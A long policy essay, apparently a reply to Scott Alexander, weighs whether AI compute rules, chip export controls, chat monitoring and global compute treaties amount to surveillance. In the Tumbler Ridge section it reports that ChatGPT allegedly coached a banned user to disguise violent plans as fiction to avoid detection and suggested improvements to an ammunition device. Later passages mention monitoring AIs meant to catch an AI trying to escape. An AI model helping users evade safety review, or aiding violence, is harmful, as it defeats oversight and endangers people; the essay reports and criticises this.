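Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The Commerce Department had long advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The House tried to change this by passing the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

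The bill printed in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) contains no requirement to identify customers. It would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access by any "foreign person" if the Secretary determined that the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the term meant people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the bill's definition names no countries.

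The bill also doesn't exempt chips inside the United States. Export law generally counts anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident as a foreign person, with exceptions for refugees and some others. A graduate student on a visa in Boston who rented a chip in Virginia could therefore fall under the bill if the Secretary made the necessary finding. The sponsors were plainly thinking of Chinese AI companies, but they let Commerce decide how broadly to apply the bill. The department would have to brief two congressional committees on planned rules but would not need their approval.

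The Senate had not passed the bill when Commerce issued a rule on remote access in mid-November. A company now needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows the center gives companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s would exceed it. Those chips would take about four years at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold is low for a frontier developer, though it is far above anything a student would rent.

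The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that data centers serving Chinese companies must identify their end users. The requirement works through the chip seller, which Commerce expects to obtain the data center's know-your-customer (KYC) information, including whether Chinese owners control any of its customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knew about a violation. The National Law Review explains that the rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States because their chips haven't been exported.

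The threshold for needing a license applies to the combined computing power available to all the Chinese-owned companies at a data center and any data centers linked to it. An operator can't add that up without knowing who owns each company it serves, so even a small German firm may have to explain its ownership. The threshold depends on how much computing power these companies can use at once, not how long they use it. At $2.50 an hour each, 758 H100s would cost only about $950 for half an hour, although few providers would rent out so many so briefly.

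Commerce may not have the authority for all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law, then claimed much of the same power without one. The rule took effect on November 19, with comments open until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies object to the threshold and to the way Commerce adds up linked data centers.

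### The comparison with banks

Alexander thinks know-your-customer (KYC) rules for chip makers hardly matter when his bank already knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich and, he says, would alert the government if the seller were Iranian. His bank does keep a record of the payment, but it doesn't report ordinary purchases. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks mainly report cash transactions above $10,000 and transactions they find suspicious. Sanctions law also requires them to block and report some much smaller payments, but not simply because the seller is Iranian.

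The history of these reports gives critics of compute KYC their best evidence. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972, when that sum bought what nearly $80,000 buys today, and kept it there for more than fifty years. Inflation brought smaller and smaller transactions under the rule without anyone deciding that it should. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that collects these cash reports, received more than 20 million in fiscal year 2023.

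Reports of suspicious activity grew from about 81,000 in 1997 to 4.6 million in fiscal 2023. Part of the increase came from new rules that extended the reporting duty to casinos, stockbrokers and money transmitters. Banks also tend to report when in doubt, because regulators can fine them for missing a criminal but rarely punish them for reporting an innocent customer. The law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report. The November chip rule gives sellers a similar incentive to ask too many questions, since they risk a violation if they ask too few and otherwise risk only annoying their customers.

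The government has also found new purposes for bank reports. Congress wrote the 1970 law mainly to catch tax evaders and organized criminals, and in 2001 it added counterterrorism intelligence to the law's purposes. In March 2025, to find drug cartels' money, FinCEN ordered money-service businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. It later raised the threshold to $1,000.

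Reporting duties can also shrink. In the same month as the border order, the Treasury exempted American companies from a new rule that would have required about 32 million businesses to report their owners. Still, reporting duties in banking generally grew for half a century.

Alexander himself calls bank monitoring a surveillance state, in order to accuse Plan A's critics of inconsistency. That is fair to critics who have never objected to bank monitoring, but those who do object have good reason to oppose a second system like it. A fixed compute threshold could also become outdated much faster than the $10,000 cash threshold did. If the price of a given amount of chip performance falls 30 percent a year, as Alexander says, it drops by seven-eighths in about six years. Inflation took about fifty years to reduce the value of $10,000 by that much.

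### The comparison with controlled medicines

Alexander also draws a comparison with controlled drugs such as Xanax and Adderall. He points out that a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14 despite the controls, and that people who don't make it are mostly unaffected. But Alexander, who is a doctor, admits that the rules are extremely burdensome in other ways. Doctors fill out more forms and argue with pharmacists, while patients miss prescriptions and sometimes face crippling shortages.

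The comparison with drug regulation works fairly well for buyers of chips. A chip factory resembles a drug factory, and a company like Google resembles a pharmacy, which must register and keep its stock secure. But someone who rents a chip for an afternoon resembles the patient, whose name goes into a state prescription database along with the drug, the dose and the prescriber. If compute rules treated renters the same way, every student who rented a chip would have a government record, but Plan A's chip rules don't go that far.

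Doctors use the databases to spot patients who get the same drug from several prescribers, but the police use them too. Oregon required investigators to get a court order first. In 2017, a federal appeals court held that the Drug Enforcement Administration could obtain Oregon's records with its own subpoenas because federal law overrides the state's rule. Federal law could override privacy protections in a state compute law in the same way.

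### What would keep a threshold in place?

Commerce faces few obstacles under current export law if it wants to lower a compute threshold. It can change its export rules without first giving notice or taking comments, as it did in January. An earlier rule from January 2025 would have let companies send each customer more than twice the November amount every year without a license. The two figures measure different things, since the older one limited shipments and the newer one limits what Chinese-owned companies can use, but Commerce was free to choose both. WilmerHale also notes that the November rule provides for "is informed" letters, like the one Anthropic received in June, so staying below the threshold doesn't guarantee an exemption.

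Some policy groups already want to broaden the Remote Access Security Act, which has not yet passed. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly and should cover more of them.

Business opposition has been the most effective restraint so far. The Commerce Department abandoned enforcement of the January 2025 rule within months, after protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster. Cloud providers would probably also fight a rule that made them verify every customer's identity, even for short rentals, because the checks would be expensive and drive away customers. But large providers can absorb the cost more easily than small ones, and might accept the checks in exchange for easier exports.

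A statute would protect small renters more reliably. Congress could exempt any customer who used less than, say, 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, which would cost about $700,000 at $2.50 per H100-hour. The statute could require a new vote to lower that threshold and raise it automatically as computing became cheaper. A large developer might try to split its work among many accounts, so providers would still have to look for accounts with the same owner or payment method, but they could limit that search to customers renting hundreds of chips.

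## Who sees what people ask AI systems?

Customer checks record who rents a chip. A company that runs a chatbot can also read what each user types, and the large AI companies already search those conversations for signs of danger. This monitoring tracks individuals more directly than any other AI safety practice, and most of it began as company policy rather than law.

### From an automated flag to the police

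OpenAI uses classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories. When they detect a user who seems to be planning to hurt someone, they send the conversation to a small team of human reviewers, according to OpenAI's August 2025 statement *Helping people when they need it most*. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, from April 2026, explains that reviewers look at the context because software can miss intent and nuance. The reviewers may dismiss the flag, ask for a closer review or ban the user. After a ban, OpenAI tries to close the person's other accounts and prevent new ones, but users can appeal.

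Reviewers may also refer a case to the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In the August 2025 statement, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. A few weeks later, Sam Altman announced an exception for minors. If a user under 18 was considering suicide, the company would try to reach the user's parents, and if it couldn't reach them and the danger was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

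Reviewers can only read what the company has kept. OpenAI generally stores a chat until the user deletes it, then erases it within 30 days. Under its 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic keeps conversations for five years if the user lets it train models on them, and for 30 days otherwise. If its classifiers flag a conversation, it can keep the conversation for two years and the classifiers' scores for seven. Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, so there is no stored text to review later.

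OpenAI publishes how often governments ask for its users' data. The figures below come from its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* and *Trust & transparency*.

| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For account records without conversations | 224 | 620 |
| For the content of conversations | 75 | 146 |
| In emergencies | 10 | 28 |

In the earlier period, OpenAI handed over data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content, which covered 84 accounts. These are small numbers for a service with hundreds of millions of users, although requests for content nearly doubled in six months.

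OpenAI volunteers far more information about child abuse. In the first half of 2026, it sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organization that reviews them and passes them to the police. According to OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting*, a report may identify the user and the victim and include the illegal material itself, and several reports may concern the same user.

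The company's headline figures don't show how many people it banned over violence, how many it reported to the police on its own initiative, or how many flagged users turned out to be harmless. Outsiders would need those numbers to judge whether the system is accurate.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home, then five children and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed herself, according to Malay Mail's *OpenAI says it would now alert police over potential threats* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

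BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that an automated review had flagged messages that mentioned gun violence. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to alert the police, and some thought the messages pointed to real violence. The company decided not to alert them. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI's vice president for global policy wrote that reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning" at the time (O'Leary, 2026). The letter also discloses that Van Rootselaar had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

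In September, the magazine *Mother Jones* published what it said were extracts from the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. The magazine reported that OpenAI had banned her first account over talk of attacking a famous shopping mall, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. On her second account, ChatGPT allegedly advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction to avoid being flagged again. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) reports that a later article said the chatbot had called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and suggested improvements.

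OpenAI's software did catch her the first time, but the company decided the risk was too low to report and didn't notice when she came back. Nobody can know whether reporting her would have saved anyone. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) said after the attack that officers had visited the home over mental-health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned.

OpenAI loosened its criteria for referrals between banning Van Rootselaar's first account and the shooting. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred, and O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account if it found it today. After the shooting, OpenAI also promised to improve its detection of banned users who return and to review its classifiers' thresholds. Solomon's office said that by September the company was in direct contact with the RCMP's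 cybercrime center and had reviewed past cases, but that it was too early to call these measures sufficient. The Canadian AI Safety Institute was still reviewing the company's practices.

The case also shows who can obtain a chat history afterward. The RCMP said every company had complied with its requests. But *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI for negligence, says the company refused to give the province the shooter's chats. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Brandon Sun, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also gone to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents. Resisting such demands may protect users' privacy, but in this case it would also keep evidence from the company's opponent in a lawsuit.

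### What Canada has proposed

Canada's justice minister threatened legislation soon after the shooting, and in June the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. If a user says they intend to kill or seriously injure themselves or someone else, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct them to a crisis service where a person is available. Companies would also have to be open about their thresholds for reporting such cases, according to Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026), but they would not have to report anyone to the police. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes the transparency duty as a substitute for a duty to report.

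The bill also states that operators don't have to "proactively search content" for harmful material, as Western Standard's *Liberals table bill banning social media accounts for children under 16* notes. That is less reassuring for chatbots than for social media, because a chatbot can't interrupt a user who threatens violence unless software examines what every user writes. No employee would have to read the messages, though, and the bill wouldn't require the company to keep them.

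On December 1, a parliamentary committee was still studying the bill, and the minister responsible said he was open to reasonable amendments. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association worries that platforms afraid of fines would suppress lawful but controversial speech, according to HeadTopics' *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns* (2026). DLA Piper expects that some provisions could take years to take effect, even if the bill passed quickly.

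A separate Canadian bill, C-22, would require electronic service providers to keep metadata, which records who communicated and when but not what they wrote, for up to six months. It would also make that data easier for the police and intelligence agents to get, in some cases without a warrant, according to The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026). The government defends the bill by pointing to extortion threats on WhatsApp. The House of Commons has approved it, and the Senate has proposed amendments on privacy and security. Because the bill is meant for ordinary policing, defeating AI safety proposals would not stop it.

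### Why companies monitor, and which laws make them

Companies monitor conversations partly to prevent catastrophes. That is why they use classifiers that check for help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and why Anthropic decided to require 30 days of storage for Claude Fable 5. Companies also monitor for crimes that the police dealt with long before AI, as with OpenAI's referrals over violence and its child abuse reports.

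Self-harm is a much more common problem. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If OpenAI reported all of them, it would be sending the police to people in distress, most of whom had threatened nobody else.

Companies also store conversations for commercial reasons, such as improving their products, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Anthropic says the conversations it keeps for five years will help it detect misuse as well as train better models, but the five-year storage depends on whether the user allows training. A user who wants less of their writing kept can start by declining.

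The laws that require monitoring or reporting mostly deal with crime and self-harm. American companies must report child abuse material when they find it, but federal law doesn't require them to look for it. California and New York require companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. China's 2023 rules on generative AI go much further, requiring providers to act against users who break the law with their services, keep records and report to the authorities. No American law on frontier models contains such a duty, and the European code of practice only lists privacy-preserving logging as one option.

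*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that companies already monitor and report chats, and that Plan A is the only realistic way to end this because it calls for zero data retention in consumer AI. Alexander is right that companies monitor chats, but his example is a user whom the company chose not to report. With zero retention, a classifier could still block a dangerous answer as the user typed, but reviewers couldn't go back over weeks of messages to see whether a threat was serious. Plan A itself would cap the total amount of unlogged use.

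### False alarms, subpoenas and silence

Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 500 are planning an attack. Its classifier catches 90 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It flags 450 attackers and about 500,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. Employees then have to read the conversations of everyone flagged. If they clear 99 percent of the innocent people and miss none of the attackers, the police get 5,450 names, about one in twelve of which belongs to an attacker.

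These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever software looks for something very rare. A lower threshold for referral, like the one OpenAI adopted in the months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, catches more attackers but also sends the police to more innocent people. A false alarm can also do more harm than a refused answer, since someone whose novel includes a school shooting may lose an account or have armed officers come to their door.

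Al-Sibai reported in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that many users were outraged when OpenAI disclosed its referral policy in 2025. People who expect a stranger to read their questions may stop asking them. The legal scholar Jon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell significantly after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the American government, even though reading them was legal. Monitoring chatbots could have a stronger effect, because people tell them about their illnesses, marriages and debts.

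Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that he saw little difference between reporting what people tell a chatbot and having Google monitor and report on emails. The comparison works for what users write but not for the chatbot's replies, because Google doesn't write the replies to people's emails. If the *Mother Jones* account is accurate, ChatGPT helped the shooter evade detection and improve her equipment. A company can train its model not to give such help without sending anybody's name to the police. Bill C-34 partly takes this approach by requiring companies to reduce the risk that their chatbots encourage violence.

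OpenAI replies that it has to protect the privacy of the vast majority of its users while acting on threats to life. It confines the review to a small team and allows appeals. Altman has argued that conversations with AI should have legal protection like those with a doctor or lawyer. They don't have it now, so any stored chat can end up in court.

The *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI showed that a court can override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. The order lasted until September and did not apply to customers with zero retention agreements. In January 2026, a judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The case did not concern AI safety or crime, but records that a company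 keeps to catch terrorists can also be obtained in civil cases, including divorces.

### Looking for patterns instead of people

Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in a 2024 paper, shows analysts what people use Claude for without showing them the conversations. Claude summarizes each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other private details. The system groups similar summaries, and Claude gives each group a title. The system discards groups with too few users, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify someone. An analyst sees only that many people ask for help with, say, debugging a website.

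In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages, Clio recovered the distribution of topics with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. This result does not measure privacy. Clio's privacy protection depends on a model following its instructions, which is weaker than a mathematical guarantee, and Anthropic still has to hold the original text.

Clio is good at finding groups. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts generating spam for search engines and banned those accounts, so the company can evidently trace a pattern back to the accounts behind it. The tool also exposed false alarms, such as *Dungeons & Dragons* players whose questions about combat set off a classifier for violence. But it would probably not find a lone attacker, because it discards small groups by design.

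Companies can also reserve the most dangerous functions for people who prove who they are. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals who verify their identity use its models for work that safeguards might otherwise block. The company has offered vetted institutions similar access for biology. Like screening the buyers of synthetic DNA, these programs give the company less reason to scrutinize everyone else.

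The loss of privacy falls on the people who apply. A security researcher has to give an identity document to a company that also sees which software flaws they are investigating. That seems reasonable for people who want help breaking into computer systems, but much less so for someone asking how a virus works. So it matters a great deal which requests require identification, and at present each company decides that for itself.

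### What open-weight models change

None of this monitoring applies to an open-weight model running on someone's own computer. The developer never receives the user's text, so it can't review it or hand it over in response to a subpoena. This is the best privacy argument for open models, and it holds even if one trusts today's companies, because they could later change their policies or be ordered by a court to disclose the text they have.

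Few people can run the best open models this way. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 500 gigabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary laptop. Most people who want such a model therefore rent a server or use a hosting company, which may ask for identification or keep logs. Smaller models run on laptops and are good enough for many private questions.

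The same privacy protects people with bad intentions. Someone planning an attack has a strong reason to move to a model that nobody monitors, while most people will stay with a monitored service because it is convenient. Heavy monitoring could therefore mainly cover innocent people. Monitoring is easiest to justify for abilities that only the most advanced closed models have, since an attacker can't get those anywhere else. This justification weakens as open models catch up.

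If governments restricted open models, more people would have to use services that can monitor them. Plan A's ban on training new open models after 2030 would have this effect gradually, as existing models became outdated. Alexander thinks the loss might be small, since companies may not keep giving away models that cost billions of dollars to train. Plan A's requirement that developers publish their research is meant to let companies in several countries build comparable models. Users could then choose who sees their questions, but this would not let them ask in private. Alexander also admits that a government might adopt the ban and skip the publication requirement.

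A production ban would apply to a small number of companies. Inspectors would look for large training runs, and nobody would need to know what was on private hard drives. Governments could also forbid websites to host certain models. That would affect more companies and slow the models' spread, but it would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

A ban on possessing copies of the weights would be different, because weights are ordinary files that anyone can copy, rename or encrypt. The police could enforce it as they enforce bans on illegal images, by following tips and getting warrants, but they would miss most copies. If the government believed that one remaining copy could cause a catastrophe, it would have to scan private computers or internet traffic on a huge scale, and the charge of a surveillance state would then be fully justified.

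In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Many developers feared it would make it a crime to download open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Hawley said the bill's purpose was to stop helping China's AI industry. Congress did not pass it.

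## Would a global limit on AI computing require watching everyone?

Searching private computers for a forbidden model would be mass surveillance. Supporters of a global limit on computing power hope to make such searches unnecessary by stopping anyone from training the model. Governments would have to know where the world's AI chips are and check what the owners do with them. How far these checks would reach into private life depends on how low the limit is, how long it has to last, and whether inspectors can check a chip's work without reading it.

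### Three proposed limits

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the AI-risk advocacy group Future of Life Institute, proposed one such limit in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Under his proposal, no developer could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model, or more than 10²⁰ operations a second (about 100,000 H100 chips) to run one. The United States would start by registering every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Linked chips that could together perform 10¹⁸ operations a second (about 1,000 H100s) would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. An international agency modeled on the one that inspects nuclear plants would later take over, and it could lower the limits if better algorithms made them too high.

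A November 2025 draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets the training limit a thousand times lower. MIRI's leaders think that a superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and have governments monitor runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power in one place than 16 H100 chips provide would have to keep the hardware in a declared, monitored data center. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000. They think the restrictions might have to last for decades.

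Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree on a limit to how capable AI systems may become and raise it together, rather than set a fixed number. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), they would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Alexander wrote parts of the plan but is not one of its named authors.

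| | *Keep the Future Human* | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model, 10²⁰ operations a second to run it | 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model | A ceiling on capability that rises over time |
| Who must register | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOP, with extra checks on clusters of about 1,000 H100s | Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place | Chip factories, chip buyers and data centers |
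| Inspections | Chips report their use to national agencies, and later to an international one | Monitored data centers, and inspections of suspected secret sites | Each power audits the other's data centers |
| Research | No general ban | Ban on work that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating easier | Companies publish their methods, and the powers ban some of them case by case |
| Open-weight models | Same limits as other models | Same limits as other models | No new ones after 2030 |
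| Consumer hardware | Far below the thresholds | Far below the thresholds | Possible tax or redesign if production doubles |
| Violators | Chips stop without permission, and developers of the most dangerous systems face strict liability | Sanctions, and as a last resort sabotage or military force | Either power can halt the other's chips |

The two numerical limits would affect very different people. At $2.50 an hour for an H100 running at full speed, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $700 million. A run of 10²² FLOP, where MIRI's monitoring starts, would cost about $7,000. Many university groups and a few hobbyists spend that much, so the treaty would give governments records of some of their projects. It would not cover home computers, since matching 16 H100s takes nearly a hundred RTX 4090 gaming cards.

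### Finding the chips

Plan A depends on both powers knowing where the chips are. Only a few companies design AI chips and a few factories make them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the production line. Most existing chips are in data centers that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant can supply. Governments would try to trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips.

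The governments would then move the chips to licensed data centers, which the plan calls whitesites, and each government would send auditors to the other's data centers. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. Alexander recently recommended grants to organizations building it.

For every million chips, 15,000 would stay hidden. If those were H100s running at full speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 77 days. But the project calculates that a secret program with the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and Plan A is meant to finish its work before then. This tolerance for missing chips is the best reason to believe Plan A could stay out of private homes. If one hidden chip could cause a catastrophe, governments would face something like Bostrom's easy bomb and would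 have to search everywhere.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 states have joined, also regulates sites. Companies that handle certain chemicals above set quantities must declare them and admit inspectors. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, though none ever has. The convention has not led governments to follow everyone who buys chemicals. But it failed to stop Syria from using chemical weapons after joining, so inspections limited to declared sites can miss a government determined to cheat.

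Under Plan A, cryptographic software would eventually let either power halt the other's chips at any time. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* predicts that governments would use cruder kill switches until the software is ready. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction, because a country that stopped its rival's chips would expect to lose its own. Vitalik Buterin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers this a big improvement on a switch that lets its holder shut down opponents' chips while keeping its own running.

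The switch reveals nothing about anyone's work, but a government could use it for reasons unrelated to AI safety. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a scenario in which China, if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, might halt everyone's chips to get ahead. The essay also points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. These are serious objections to the deal, but they concern war and economic damage rather than surveillance.

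### Phones, laptops and gaming cards

Alexander says nobody would need a license for a phone or laptop. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's current phones and computers, linked together. If about 8 billion are in use, that means 400 to 800 million devices. He thinks the Chinese government might barely be able to assemble that many, but not secretly.

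Plan A might cap consumer hardware if an AI-driven boom doubled production. At current growth rates, Alexander expects production to double in the mid-2030s. The cap could use a cap-and-trade system, in which governments would fix the total amount of hardware and manufacturers would buy and sell permits to make it. Buyers would pay for the permits through higher prices, as they do with a fuel tax, and shops wouldn't need to ask for their names.

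This would restrict people without watching them. It would also start surprisingly early. If the number of devices in the world doubled, a secret developer would still need the same hundreds of millions of them, which would then be 2.5 to 5 percent of the total. The trigger makes more sense if training needs less computing power by then, but in that case a fixed amount of consumer hardware would also become more dangerous each year.

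The alternative is to redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it sold gaming cards that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut its speed roughly in half, without sending reports to Nvidia. But the company soon accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model, and by 2022 miners had found ways around the rest. Restricting AI training may be harder, because training and ordinary uses of AI rely on much of the same arithmetic. If owners kept defeating the restrictions, a government would have to either accept the failure or start looking for modified machines, which would involve surveillance.

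### Limits on research

Better algorithms could let a developer build a dangerous model without exceeding the limit on computing. MIRI's treaty would therefore ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors can't detect this research by counting chips, so governments would have to know who is capable of doing it. In practice, they would probably interview some of those people and place auditors where they work.

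This is the clearest case of monitoring individuals in the three proposals. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Governments already supervise groups of about that size, such as people who work with dangerous pathogens. But pathogen work requires a laboratory, while anyone with a laptop and the right textbooks can do some kinds of AI research, so the number of people to monitor would grow as more people learned the subject.

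The drafters hope the ban can be narrow enough to have a negligible effect outside AI, but they don't guarantee it. They also concede that new AI capabilities or development methods could make the treaty less effective. The coalition could then widen the ban and watch more people, or let the treaty fail.

The United States has banned the spread of ideas before. Its atomic energy law restricts information about nuclear weapons even if a private citizen works it out without secret documents. In 1979, the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. Nuclear secrecy did not turn the country into a police state, but it failed to keep the ideas in this case from spreading, and anyone who learns them still needs plutonium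 or uranium to build a bomb.

Plan A mostly takes the opposite approach, which it calls total research transparency. Any data center that trains AI would record basic information, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database. Companies would also have to publish the research behind their models. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by an employee of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues that this would make it much harder for a company to build secret loyalties into AI that governments and armies depend on. But the essay predicts a more limited system of outside auditors, because full transparency would force the most powerful companies in the world to give up extremely valuable intellectual property.

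These records would expose companies' secret methods, but not their customers' secrets. Plan A would still restrict some research. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds in 2031 that it may be able to build AI that learns on the job from small amounts of data. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until both countries agree to a ban.

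*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such a disagreement except exchanging threats. A Plan A author replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. A researcher whose method two presidents had just banned would also have no obvious place to appeal.

Publishing research would also help others train capable models cheaply. *Introducing Plan A* acknowledges that AI that now takes a city-sized data center may one day need only a university's hardware, and that verification would then be impossible because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers. Alexander writes that stopping this process entirely might require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown. Plan A tries to avoid the problem by finishing within a decade or two. The problem is bigger for MIRI's treaty,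 which might have to last much longer.

### When the state can read the inference

Data centers use the same kinds of chips to train models and to answer users. To confirm that a data center isn't secretly training a forbidden model, inspectors therefore need evidence of what its chips are doing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the taps Plan A uses to get this evidence would let governments read most of what people do in an economy that depends on AI. The essay compares this to giving the government physical access to every file on your computer.

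Alexander's description of the plan gives the critic more support. In the 2030s, AI systems would run in heavily guarded data centers while AIs from other companies and countries watched everything they did and reported anything suspicious to human monitors. This is meant to catch an AI that tries to escape, but the monitoring AIs would also see whatever it was working on, such as a user's divorce petition. Alexander says that none of the downsides of Plan A's chip rules involve a surveillance state. That may be true of the chip rules, but monitoring AIs at work is a separate part of the plan.

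Some of the monitoring would extend beyond data centers. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes a passage in which member countries restrict AI-enabled industry to special economic zones with similar transparency requirements. *Introducing Plan A* says all parties would heavily monitor these zones to prevent a new arms race and to stop people from using advanced technology to make weapons. People working in the zones would presumably be monitored too.

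The plan sets aside some computing power for private use. According to the critic, it would cap worldwide inference with zero data retention at 100,000 H100-equivalents, inference with a "probabilistic" version at 100 million, and inference with no such protection at 100 billion. "Probabilistic" presumably means that providers keep only a random sample of conversations. The plan author who replied did not dispute these figures, though the AI Futures Project was still revising the plan in late September, according to Timewell.

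| Data retention | Cap in H100-equivalents | Share of the total | For a world of 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 0.0001% | One for every 80,000 people |
| Probabilistic | 100 million | 0.1% | One for every 80 people |
| No protection | 100 billion | 99.9% | 12.5 for each person |

Only about one part in a million of the permitted computing power could run with a full guarantee of privacy. But the permitted maximum is 100 billion H100-equivalents, and the world has far fewer. If it had 50 million, all of them would fit under the probabilistic cap. The unprotected share would grow as the world built more chips and people came to depend more on AI.

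More conversations could also be private than the shares of computing power suggest. Producing one word fragment takes about two operations per parameter, so an H100 running a model with 100 billion parameters at a fifth of its top speed could process about 1,000 word fragments a second. 100,000 H100s could process about 1,000 fragments a day for every person on earth, enough for a few short questions and answers. The guarantee could therefore cover someone who asks about a rash or a debt, if a fairly weak model is good enough, but not a lawyer who has an AI read thousands of pages or a political party that runs its campaign with AI.

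Probabilistic retention would protect a single conversation better than it would protect a person. If providers kept a random 1 percent of conversations, they would keep about ten from someone who had 1,000 in a year, and the chance that they kept none would be about 1 in 23,000. A government searching these records would probably miss any particular secret, but it would learn a lot about who its opponents were.

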